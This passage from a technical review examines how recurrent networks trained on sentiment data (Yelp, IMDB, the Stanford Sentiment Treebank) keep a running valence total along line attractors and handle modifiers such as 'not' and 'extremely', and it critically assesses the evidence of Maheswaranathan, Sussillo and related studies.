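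This contradicts the prediction that all fixed points are attracting and marginally stable. Yet the network labels 92.96% of the test reviews correctly, so it must keep some record of the evidence. The state might rotate in a plane perpendicular to the readout vector, which would not affect the score, while a slow mode adds up valence in another direction. The network might instead store the evidence in the oscillation itself, for instance in its amplitude. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the mechanism "another solution" and do not say how it works.

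The vanilla RNNs trained on the other two datasets showed the usual pattern, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the oscillation. With only one network per combination of architecture and dataset, we can't tell whether training on Yelp reviews makes the oscillation more likely or whether it arose by chance in that run.

### Accuracy compared with a bag-of-words model

Maheswaranathan and colleagues report the following test accuracies:

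| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |

On Yelp, the three gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and the GRU makes 37% fewer errors than it. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beats all four networks by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On the Treebank, the GRU and the LSTM beat the bag-of-words model by about half a point or less, while the vanilla RNN and the UGRNN trail it by up to two points. The bag-of-words model wins seven of the twelve comparisons, and the vanilla RNN loses to it on every dataset.

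The leads on the Treebank are too small to mean much. If a fifth of the sentences served as the test set, the GRU's lead would be about 12 sentences. The IMDB differences are more reliable, since they would range from about 140 to 420 reviews on a test set of 25,000, half of the dataset.

A network that only counts words scores a review by summing fixed word weights, so it can at best match the best possible bag-of-words model. The IMDB accuracies are what one would expect from such a network if its count were slightly inaccurate. It has to learn its word weights indirectly, through embeddings and recurrent weights, from a dataset a tenth the size of Yelp's. Its memory may also decay. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 words keeps only 45% of the first word's contribution at the end of an 800-word review. The IMDB accuracies are therefore no evidence that the networks benefit from word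 order.

On Yelp, counting can't fully explain the results of the LSTM, the GRU or the UGRNN, unless the weights of the bag-of-words model were far from optimal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a separate mechanism for "not bad" because the gated networks outperformed the bag-of-words model. They did so by a few percentage points, and only on Yelp, which is by far the largest dataset. Learning how words modify one another may take that many examples, but the datasets also differ in text length and subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

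Similar accuracies also don't show that two classifiers give the same answers. With two labels, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. On IMDB, the GRU errs on 13.14% of the reviews and the bag-of-words model on 11.47%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 1.67% to 24.61% of them. The paper does not report the actual disagreement rate. A rate near the lower end would be much better evidence for counting than the accuracies are.

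### The reviewers' objections

Of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the third made the most substantive objections. This reviewer pointed out that the bag-of-words model is not always worse than the networks, and that the input projections separate positive from negative words to different degrees in different networks. On the Treebank, the LSTM was more accurate than the vanilla RNN even though its input projections separated the words less. Accuracy must therefore depend on more than separation along the slowest mode.

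The reviewer thought comparing the fixed points might reveal which of their properties matter for performance, since they vary in how slow they are, how long they preserve evidence and how well a linear system describes the network near them. The reviewer also asked the authors to show, at least, how "not bad" affects the hidden state.

The first reviewer mainly wanted clearer writing, with fixed points and line attractors defined before the methods, mathematical results stated as lemmas or theorems, and fuller explanations of the figures. This reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 for clarity and 8 for both originality and significance. The second reviewer found the paper very clear. The third raised their score to 8 after reading the authors' reply. According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review, all three considered the work interesting and illuminating.

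Maheswaranathan and colleagues posted the revised paper in December 2019, about five months after the first version. It has a short preliminaries subsection. A footnote on the average word embedding addresses the third reviewer's question about what "no input" should mean. The paper does not analyse "not bad" or relate the differences between fixed points to performance.

### One network per combination

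Because Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the best networks, we don't know how often training leads to a different solution. Even if the twelve networks were a random sample, one exception among them would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of under 1% to about 38%.

The task also makes the architectures likely to agree. A weighted sum of words classifies 93% of Yelp reviews correctly, so training pushes any architecture towards keeping a running total. Agreement would be more informative on a task with several equally good solutions.

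Still, networks can keep a running total in different ways. The same group studied this variation in a much larger population, though not on text, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience, using 30 random seeds for each of 96 combinations of the four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of the ℓ2 penalty. This penalty adds a term to the training loss based on the squared size of the parameters. In the task most like sentiment classification, the network received two streams of noisy numbers for 30 steps and had to compute the running sum of one of them.

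All the architectures formed approximate line attractors on this task, but they used different numbers of modes. The vanilla RNNs integrated along a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1. The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the integration over several modes. The group found this by removing modes from the linearised networks one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and measuring how much of a single input the remaining modes could retain.

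The geometry of the hidden states varied more than the arrangement of the fixed points. It depended on both the architecture and the activation function. The geometry of trained networks with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, was more like that of untrained ReLU networks than that of trained tanh networks. On the adding task, the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the activation function but not strongly on the architecture.

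These differences matter for the twelve sentiment networks because the comparison between them used only the eigenvectors of the slowest mode. Two networks could therefore have appeared to share a mechanism even if one kept the total in a single mode and the other spread it over five.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of this larger study that the arrangement of fixed points and the linearised dynamics often appear universal across architectures, but in the discussion they wrote more cautiously of "hints of universality". Their method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, and on a task that required remembering three bits they discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number. A later survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), omits these qualifications and describes networks trained on the same task as converging to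 dynamically equivalent solutions.

Other studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical hyperparameters learned qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that switch between rhythms and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent training runs.

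*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for unusual solutions by penalizing each new network during training for activity that was linearly predictable from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks did not rely on fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, and held information in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some of them did better than ordinary networks on inputs unlike the training data. None of the tasks involved text, but the results suggest that ordinary training may tend to find line attractors even when a task can be solved without them.

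The closest thing to a population study for sentiment is *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (Cotler, Tai and colleagues, 2023). It is not fully independent of the 2019 paper, since Sussillo is an author of both. Cotler, Tai and colleagues trained 20 GRUs on IMDB, ten on all the available training reviews and ten on half of them, and then trained one larger GRU, the meta-model, to imitate all 20. Changing an extra input vector makes the meta-model behave like a different one of the 20 networks or like a blend of them.

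Cotler and colleagues searched the meta-model for fixed points at several settings of the vector and found line attractors. The attractors had very similar shapes within each group of ten. They were long and thin for the networks trained on all the reviews, and shorter and wider for those trained on half. A wide band of slow points is closer to a sheet than a line, so the amount of training data may affect how closely a network approximates a line attractor.

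These results extend the evidence beyond the single best network, but the fixed points are those of the meta-model. Cotler and colleagues trained it to match the hidden states of the 20 GRUs after a learned transformation, which could hide peculiarities of individual networks. In a separate comparison, they found that GRUs and vanilla RNNs trained on IMDB formed distinct groups, so the two architectures differ in ways that a shared line attractor doesn't capture.

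### Independent analyses of sentiment networks

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, studied the weights of trained networks instead of their hidden states. They split each trained weight matrix into its random starting value and the change made by training:

W = W₀ + ΔW

They then asked how many directions the change involves. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R terms of the form s u vᵀ. Each term measures the state along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount along another, u.

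A linear network needs only one rank-one term to integrate. If W₀ is zero and ΔW = r ℓᵀ, with ℓ · r = 1, then a displacement along r persists forever, and any displacement orthogonal to ℓ vanishes in one step.

Schuessler and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM, with 256 units per layer, on the movie-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They found that training added a low-rank change to the random initial weights. The network reached its final accuracy when they kept the initial weights and only the ten largest singular-value terms of each change. When they truncated the whole weight matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the full rank to come close to that accuracy.

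Schuessler and colleagues found that, on their neuroscience tasks, shuffling the entries of the random initial weights W₀ after training badly damaged performance in most cases, because the learned change relies on those particular weights. In the sentiment LSTM, the learned change has a rank of about ten, which is enough for one slow mode and other processing. They didn't search for fixed points, so their result is compatible with a line attractor but doesn't identify one.

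Naiman and Azencot addressed the line attractor claim. Their IMDB GRU classifies 87% of the test reviews correctly, about the same as the GRU in the 2019 table. Their account of its four slow modes amounts to two counters, one for positive words and one for negative words. With a single counter, positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions along one line, whereas with two counters the pushes would point in different but not opposite directions and the states would spread over a plane. The pushes were opposite in the Yelp LSTM, which favours a single counter there. Neither group ran both analyses on the same network, so the difference could come from the networks or the methods.

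Naiman and Azencot also report that their fitted matrix C reproduces more than 99% of the GRU's classifications on the test set. This test is much easier than the one the linearised Yelp LSTM failed, because C predicts each state from the true preceding state. At the last step, the preceding state already contains nearly all the evidence, so a rule that copied it would probably agree with the GRU almost as often.

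The predicted states themselves were less accurate. The squared error averaged 9.5% of the state's squared length, so the typical error was about 31% of its length, compared with about 10% for the linearised Yelp LSTM. Some of this error is unavoidable because C does not receive the current word.

Naiman and Azencot found that one of the less persistent modes responds to phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". This fits the suspicion that something besides the count handles short phrases, but their main evidence is a few example reviews with the phrases highlighted.

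Recent papers tend to cite the line attractor as an established result without retesting it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites it in a review of earlier work on recurrent networks, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites it before turning to a different classification task.

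## A GRU trained on an artificial language with "not" and "extremely"

A network that only adds up fixed word weights, as in the linear approximation that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used for the Yelp LSTM, cannot handle negation. Suppose that "good" adds +1, "bad" adds −1 and "not" adds n. For "not good" to total −1, n must be −2, but for "not bad" to total +1, n must be +2. So "not" must change what the following word adds.

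Such a mechanism is hard to find in a network trained on real reviews, because nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers, how strong their effects are, or how many words those effects last. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) therefore started with networks trained on an artificial language in which they set these properties themselves.

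### The rules of the language

The language's valence words are "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", with values of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. Its two modifier words have no valence of their own. "Extremely" doubles the valence of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the modifiers different scopes because the Yelp data suggested that real modifiers differ in this way, and because they wanted to see how a network handles both short and long effects.

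Each review consists of 50 randomly chosen words, except that "not" cannot follow another "not" within four words and "extremely" cannot directly follow "extremely". The two modifiers can combine, so "not extremely good" counts as −2.

After every word, the network has to output the total of the modified valences so far. A short example:

| Word | Own valence | Modified valence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
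| good | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| extremely | none | none | 1 |
| good | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| not | none | none | 3 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | 4 |

A bag-of-words model that gives both modifiers a weight of zero would end with a total of 1. The negation also applies to the next three words. A second "bad" immediately after the first would raise the total to 5, while a "bad" five places after "not" would lower the total by 1 as usual.

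The first two rows show that the network must track more than a position on a line. The correct output is 1 both before and after "extremely", but the next "good" has to add 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The two hidden states must therefore differ in a direction orthogonal to the readout vector. If only one point on the line gives an output of 1, the state after "extremely" has to lie off the line.

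The training target therefore nearly requires modifiers to push the state sideways, but it leaves open which directions the network uses, how a sideways displacement changes the effect of the next word, and how the displacement disappears at the right time.

### From the modifier to the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU on this task and found a line of slow points, each with a single mode whose eigenvalue was very close to 1. Valence words move the state along this line, while "extremely" and "not" each move it off the line to a different place.

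The usual linear approximation assumes that the state is near a fixed point, which is no longer true after a modifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore kept the exact state after the modifier, h_mod, and linearised only the effect of the next word:

hₜ − F(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp(h_mod) xₜ

F(h_mod, 0) is where the state would go if no word came. The left side is therefore the difference that the word makes, separate from any movement already under way. With w as the readout vector, the word changes the output by about

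w · J_inp(h_mod) xₜ

For "good", this number is about +1 when the state is on the line, +2 just after "extremely", and −1 within the scope of "not". For "bad", the signs are reversed. The input vector for "good" is the same in all three cases, and only the input Jacobian differs.

The displacement lasts as long as the modifier's scope, one word for "extremely" and four for "not". Once the state returns to the line, words have their ordinary effects again.

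In a purely linear network the input Jacobian would be the same everywhere, so this mechanism depends on the network's nonlinearity. In a GRU, the gates provide much of it. With g for a unit's update gate and c for its candidate value, as before, the derivative of the unit's new value with respect to the input is

(1 − g) ∂c/∂x + (hₜ₋₁ − c) ∂g/∂x

The first term shrinks as the gate approaches 1. The sign of the second term depends partly on whether the unit's old value is above or below the candidate. All these quantities depend on the previous hidden state, so the same word can raise a unit's value in one state and lower it in another.

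Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that a vanilla RNN, which has no gates, could in theory use the same mechanism. The slope of tanh is always positive, so a given word always pushes a given unit of a vanilla RNN in the same direction. But the readout adds up many units, and a modifier can change their relative influence. Suppose that when units A and B both have a slope of 1, "good" changes the output by +2 through A and by −1 through B, for a total of +1. If "extremely" drives B to the flat end of its tanh curve, B stops responding and "good" changes the output by +2. If "not" does the same to A instead, "good" changes the output by −1.

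### A changed input or a changed eigenvector

It partly depends on how one writes the equations whether a modifier changes the input Jacobian or something else. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, compare two descriptions of the same vanilla RNN. One follows each unit's output, o, and the other its net input before the squashing function, a. Let W be the recurrent weights, u the external input, and D a diagonal matrix with the slope of each unit at a fixed point. Measured from the fixed point, the two linear systems are

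oₜ₊₁ = DW oₜ + D uₜ

aₜ₊₁ = WD aₜ + uₜ

A context that alters the slopes changes the effective input in the first system, where it is Du, but not in the second, where it is always u. Both systems describe the same trajectories, because o = Da. If ℓ is a left eigenvector of DW, the matching left eigenvector of WD is Dℓ, so the amount of input that enters the mode is ℓᵀDu in both. In the second system, the context acts by changing the eigenvector that selects what the network keeps.

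Pagan and colleagues cite the 2020 sentiment study as an example of the first approach. Their derivation covers vanilla RNNs that have settled under a constant context, so it does not directly apply to a GRU one word after "not". Still, it is a reason not to assume that the changed input Jacobian is the only possible explanation. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they study context-dependent decisions. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* distinguishes a change in the sensory input from a change in the selection vector, which is the left eigenvector of the slow mode. It cites a theoretical argument that the two cannot be distinguished using existing brain recordings.

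In the adding task of Smith and colleagues, the context cue was a constant signal that selected the relevant stream of numbers. Their network had two line attractors, one for each setting of the signal, and only one existed at a time. In each setting, the selection vector was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant stream. In the toy language, the cue "not" is present for only one step, so the hidden state has to carry the context through the next four words.

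### The linear approximation

To test their account, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first checked how well the linear formula predicts the output. They compared its predictions with the full nonlinear update for all the valence words, starting from states on the line, after a modifier, and after "not" followed by three neutral words. The mean absolute value of the ratio between the two was 91.8%, which they describe as 92% accuracy.

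The 92% is an average of ratios, not an error rate, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Two words with ratios of 0.6 and 1.24 would average 92%, even though the formula would be well off for both. The measure also takes absolute values, so a prediction with the wrong sign would not lower the average. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo plotted the individual predictions next to the true values, where a wrong sign would be visible.

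As in the one-step check of the Yelp LSTM, the formula starts from the exact state, so errors cannot build up. The test shows that a word's effect is nearly linear for a given state, though it still depends nonlinearly on the state.

The measure uses the readout vector w, so it captures a word's immediate effect, which can differ from its lasting effect, as in the two-unit network above. In the toy task the two should be nearly equal, because the output has to be correct right after the word and stay correct through any neutral words that follow.

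### Which modes carry the modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo next asked why the displacement lasts for one word after one modifier and four after the other. They started the GRU from its initial state, gave it a single modifier, and found the fixed point on the line closest to the resulting state. They then computed the modes of the recurrent Jacobian at that fixed point. Three modes had eigenvalues well separated from the bulk.

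They then measured the angle between the displacement, h_mod − h⋆, and each left eigenvector. A small angle means the modifier strongly activates that mode. The smallest angle for "extremely" was with a mode that decays very fast, while the smallest for "not" was with an oscillating pair of modes with complex eigenvalues.

A fast mode suits "extremely" because the displacement is still at full size when the next word arrives, and by the word after that it has been multiplied by an eigenvalue near zero. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not explain why the network uses an oscillating pair for "not", but the reason may be that the scope of "not" ends abruptly. A displacement along a real mode shrinks by the same factor at every word, so it can't stay large for four words and then vanish at the fifth.

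An oscillation can match the rule more closely than a real mode can. With a rotation of 22.5° per word and no decay, the displacement along one direction would be 1, 0.92, 0.71, 0.38 and 0 at the five words after "not". A real mode that also fell from 1 to 0.38 by the fourth word would still be at 0.28 at the fifth. The oscillation's match is imperfect because the rule requires full reversal at all of the first four words, and some decay would have to limit the negative displacement after the fifth. The GRU's nonlinearity could partly correct these mismatches.

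### Removing the modes

Because a mode can be active without the network relying on it, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed modes one at a time from the state after the modifier, ran the full nonlinear update with the word "bad", and measured how much the output changed. They removed complex modes in pairs. They then removed modes cumulatively, in decreasing order of their effect on the output.

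Removing the single fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair did the same for "not", even with three neutral words between "not" and "bad". The angles had identified the same modes.

The effect predictably disappears with the displacement, because a state back on the line contains no trace of the modifier and the network treats "bad" as plain "bad". The more informative result is that removing just one of the GRU's modes is enough to eliminate the effect of "extremely", and removing one pair is enough for "not". The removal used the real network, not its linearisation, so modes computed at a fixed point on the line remain meaningful for states some distance away from it.

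The published removal tests cover one valence word and modifiers at the start of the review. Training requires "not" to work at any running total, and so at many positions along the line. The tests do not check whether the same modes implement "not" after, say, 30 words with a total of +12, or whether the network still processes "extremely" correctly when the pair for "not" is removed.

### What the training target builds in

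The toy network receives a target after each of the 50 words, and training minimises the squared difference between output and target. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo chose these targets because they could then define exactly what each modifier should do. A network that classifies reviews receives only one label for the whole text, and its training uses cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

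The choice limits what the toy results can show about ordinary classifiers. A network that has to output a running total after every word must store that total, so a line attractor here is little evidence that review classifiers form one. The sideways displacement is also little evidence about review classifiers. In the toy task "not" must leave the output unchanged, but in a review classifier "not" may lower the score by itself, for instance if unhappy customers use the word more often. A review classifier could also correct for "not" several words late without penalty, as long as the final score is right.

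Squared error also requires the toy network to get sizes right, since "extremely good" must count exactly twice as much as "good", whereas a classifier with two labels only has to get the final sign right. The artificial language sets the scopes of the modifiers at one and four words, so the time scales of the modes show that the GRU learned these rules but are not evidence about English. Treating negation as exact reversal is also a simplification. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite linguistic work in which negation behaves more like adding a fixed shift than like multiplying by −1.

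An earlier study gives some evidence that a GRU can learn a similar solution without a target at every step. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, trained 20 GRUs with 15 hidden units each on arithmetic written out in words, such as "(ten minus (five plus three))", using the value of the whole expression as the target. A "minus" before a bracket reverses the sign of everything inside, so it works like a "not" that applies to the whole bracket.

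Hupkes and colleagues considered two ways to solve such expressions from left to right. With a recursive strategy, the network would set the 10 aside, compute 5 + 3 = 8 and then subtract. With a cumulative strategy, it would update a running result at every number, going from 10 to 5 to 2, and separately track whether to add or subtract the next one. To find out which strategy the GRUs followed, they trained small models called diagnostic classifiers to predict from the hidden state the quantities that each strategy would need. The results fitted the cumulative strategy better. Like the toy GRU, this strategy separates a running total from a temporary setting that changes the sign of the next input. However, a successful diagnostic classifier shows only that the hidden state contains a quantity, whereas removing the modes from the toy GRU showed that its output depends on them.

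## A GRU that handles negation and intensifiers in Yelp reviews

Unlike the toy language, real reviews come with no list of modifier words, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to find them by examining a trained network. They used their most accurate classifier, a GRU that labels 95.84% of the Yelp test reviews correctly. Before looking for modifiers, they checked that word order affects the network.

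### Shuffling the words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words in each test review and ran the trained networks on the shuffled text. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 1,600 more errors on a test set of about 40,000 reviews. The LSTM and UGRNN had similar drops, and the vanilla RNN had almost none.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the shuffled accuracy as close to that of their bag-of-words model, which reaches 93.57%. But the GRU originally led that model by only 2.3 points, and shuffling lowers its accuracy by 4 points, to about 91.8%. One likely reason it falls below the bag-of-words model is that shuffling creates false negations as well as breaking up real ones. If "not" lands in front of "delicious", for example, the network gives less weight to a word of praise. Shuffling also moves words to and from the start and end of the review, where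 the GRU gives them extra weight. The 4-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the GRU gains from word order.

A few hand-made examples show the same difference between the architectures. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave each network "awesome" and "awful" on their own, after "extremely", and after "not". The outputs of the gated networks changed with the preceding word, while the vanilla RNN gave nearly the same output for "awesome" whatever came before it. The GRU also correctly ranked three versions of a short review: one plain, one with "extremely" and "definitely" added, and one with "not" and "don't".

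### Finding modifier words without a list

In the toy GRU, a modifier works by changing the input Jacobian, and with it the effect of the next word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo turned this observation into a search. They started from a point h⋆ on the line attractor, fed the GRU a single word, and compared the input Jacobian before and after:

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h⋆), where h_mod = F(h⋆, x_mod)

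They then reduced this matrix to one number, its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In this study, each word enters the network as a vector with a 1 in the word's position and zeros elsewhere, so the input Jacobian has one column for each of the 90,000 words in the vocabulary. Each column is a linear estimate of the deflection that word would cause. The norm measures how much the first word changes the deflections of all possible next words taken together.

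Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed this number for the 10,000 most common words in the dataset. A small share of these words cause far larger changes than the rest. They counted every word with a norm above 0.1 as a modifier. They call this threshold arbitrary and report that none of their results depends much on it.

Many of the words above the threshold are expected, such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Others are less intuitive, including "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". The numbers make sense in reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposite verdicts, so the effect of "stars" has to depend on the word before it.

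"Poisoning" and "worst" are harder to explain as modifiers, and their norms may be large for another reason. In the Yelp LSTM, the input Jacobian varied somewhat between fixed points. If the same is true of the GRU, a word with very strong valence could change the Jacobian by moving the state a long way along the line. The norm also weights all 90,000 columns equally, so a change that affects only rare words counts as much as one that affects "good" and "bad". And it includes changes perpendicular to the readout vector, which have no immediate effect on the score. A norm above 0.1 therefore makes a word a candidate modifier, but it doesn't show how the word changes the effect of the words after it.

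The search can also miss some modifiers. It tests words one at a time, so it can't detect multi-word modifiers such as "a lot less". It keeps the starting point h⋆ fixed, so it would miss a word that acts as a modifier only in certain contexts, such as when the review so far is strongly negative.

### Barcodes

To see what each candidate does, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed how much it changes the effect of a following word x on the score:

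barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ_inp x

Here w is the readout vector. They chose 200 words to follow the modifier, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative according to a separate bag-of-words model. The 200 values form the modifier's barcode.

The barcode of "the" is close to zero for all 200 words, so a word has nearly the same effect after "the" as without it. The barcode of "extremely" is positive for positive words and negative for negative words, so it strengthens both. The barcode of "not" has the opposite pattern. After "not", positive words raise the score less, or lower it, and negative words lower the score less, or raise it.

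A barcode gives only the change, which has to be added to the word's ordinary effect. The sign of the change alone doesn't show whether a modifier weakens that effect or reverses it. Suppose "great" normally raises the score by 2. If its value in the barcode of "not" is −1, "not great" still raises the score by 1. If the value is −2, the two cancel, and if it is −4, "not great" lowers the score by 2.

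A barcode also shows only the immediate effect on the score, and part of that effect fades over the following words in this GRU. To find how much of the modification lasts until the end of a long review, one would replace w with ℓ₁, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, as in the analysis of the Yelp LSTM.

### The modifier subspace

A barcode describes one modifier at a time, so to compare them all, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo applied principal components analysis to the hidden states that modifier words produce. They made the components perpendicular to the line attractor to exclude any valence of the modifiers themselves. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance, so the modifiers push the state into something close to a plane, although hundreds of directions were available.

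Negators such as "not" and "never" lie on one side of this plane, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" lie on the other. This arrangement makes sense if the input Jacobian changes roughly in proportion to the displacement, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later assume to build a formula that fits the GRU closely. Negation and emphasis can then share the same directions, because if a push one way strengthens the words that follow, a push the other way weakens them or, if it is large enough, reverses them.

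The sideways pushes don't show up in a plot of the first two principal components of all the states the GRU visits, because those states vary much more in other directions. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the pushes only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian. So the small share of the variance that such a plot leaves out can determine how a network responds to the next word.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also computed a barcode for each of the two components. The two barcodes have broadly the same shape, so the components seem to differ mainly in how fast a displacement along them decays. However, the word "stars" has a large value only in the barcode of the first component. Correspondingly, "zero" and "five" push the state only along the first component, which decays faster. A number normally comes right before "stars", so remembering it for longer would not help.

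### How long a modifier lasts

To measure the decay, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the GRU "extremely" or "not" followed by padding tokens, which carry no content, and tracked the state's distance from the line attractor. The state returned to the line within about 5 to 10 steps, following an exponential curve. English, unlike the toy language, has no rule that ends a negation abruptly after four words, so a gradual decay may be good enough.

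Averaged over the modifier words, the time constant is 2.6 words for the first component and 4.3 for the second. From these numbers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that the scope of modifiers lasts for "tens of tokens". The formula for exponential decay, e^(−k/τ), gives the share of a displacement that remains after k further words:

| Further words | First component (τ = 2.6) | Second component (τ = 4.3) |
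|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 63% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% |

The displacement affects the word right after the modifier at full strength. Little of it is left after 10 more words, and practically none after 20. For a tenth of it to survive 20 words, the time constant would have to be about 8.7 words, twice the average of the slower component. The time constants vary between modifiers, so a few may last that long, but "tens of tokens" is too high for a typical modifier. The state returns to the line within 5 to 10 steps, which suggests a shorter scope, and in their discussion Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe effects that last a few words.

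They also say that their estimate agrees with human judgements of scope, but the studies they cite either point to short distances or don't give a distance in words. For *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, Strohm and Klinger (2018) collected 1,000 tweets, and one author marked which modifiers apply to which emotion words. They then tested a rule that a modifier applies to the next n words unless punctuation or a word like "but" comes first. The rule worked best with n = 2. On held-out examples, it beat both a method based on sentence parsing and a trained classifier.

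Strohm and Klinger had expected a larger number because an earlier study of negation on Twitter found an average of 3.8 words. They suggest their figure is lower because they considered only emotion words, not everything a modifier affects. Either figure fits the GRU, whose modifiers keep about half of their displacement after two words and 20–40% after four.

Grammar also limits the scope of negation, and no fixed number of words captures that limit. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, built a program called SO-CAL that scores a text by adding up values from hand-made dictionaries. When SO-CAL finds a positive or negative word, it searches backwards for a negator. One version searches as far as the nearest clause boundary. The other, which worked better, continues only while each word it passes is on a list that includes articles and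 forms of "to be". Neither version sets a maximum distance, and Taboada and colleagues stress that negation often works at long range. In their example "Out of every one of the fourteen tracks, none of them approach being weak", four words separate "none" from "weak".

The measurements on the GRU can't show whether the effect of a word like "not" ends at a full stop or at "but", because the decay test used only padding tokens. In "not good. Great service", two tokens separate "not" from "great": "good" and the full stop. If the full stop has no effect of its own, the slower component still has 63% of its displacement when the GRU reaches "great", and the GRU will discount the praise. But every token can move the state, so the GRU may have learned to return to the line at a full stop or at "but". Repeating the decay test with these tokens in place of padding would show whether it did.

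### Removing the modifier subspace

The barcodes and the decay times describe how the GRU behaves, but they don't establish that its accuracy depends on the sideways displacements. To test this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the full network and removed the part of the hidden state that lies in the modifier subspace after every word. With M as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

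h → h − M Mᵀ h

This test used three directions instead of two. If the modifier subspace handles negation and emphasis, as hypothesized, removing it should disable both but leave the running total intact.

On the three short reviews, the outputs for the versions with "extremely" and "not" collapsed towards the output for the plain version, which stayed the same. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did with shuffled words. Removing three random directions instead had almost no effect.

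Removing random directions is a weak control. If the GRU has 256 units, like those of Aitken and colleagues, three random directions contain on average only 3/256, or about 1.2%, of a state's squared length, so removing them barely changes the state. A stricter control would remove three directions in which the state varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace but which don't affect the input Jacobian. The short reviews partly make up for this, because if the removal had simply damaged the network, results on the plain version should have worsened too.

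Without modifiers, the GRU should act as a word counter, but at about 91.8% it does worse than the bag-of-words model. A likely cause is that the two models learned their word weights under different conditions. The bag-of-words model can compensate for its inability to process negation, for instance by giving "not" a negative weight. The GRU learned the effects of single words together with the modifiers, so those effects are no longer the best ones when the modifiers are removed. False negations can't explain the gap, because negation no longer works.

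The similar drops in accuracy suggest that most of what the GRU gains from word order depends on the modifier subspace. The evidence would be stronger if shuffling the words and removing the subspace caused errors on the same reviews, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compare only the total accuracies.

### The LSTM and the vanilla RNN

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated four parts of the analysis on an LSTM trained on the same reviews: the search for modifiers, the response to "extremely" and "not", the modifier subspace, and the barcodes. The results closely resembled those for the GRU, and they report similar results for the UGRNN. The LSTM results help explain why it makes fewer errors than a bag-of-words model on Yelp, which counting along a line attractor could not explain in the 2019 study.

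The vanilla RNN has no clear modifier subspace and doesn't process modifiers correctly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect this is because vanilla RNNs are hard to train, which would fit the findings of Collins and colleagues.

The Yelp accuracies of all four networks match those in the 2019 study to the second decimal, so these are probably the same trained networks. If so, the vanilla RNN that fails on "not" is also the one with the unstable oscillation, which is another reason not to blame the architecture. Training another vanilla RNN with a different random seed would then be more informative than analyzing this unusual one further.

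### Does "not" reverse valence or shift it?

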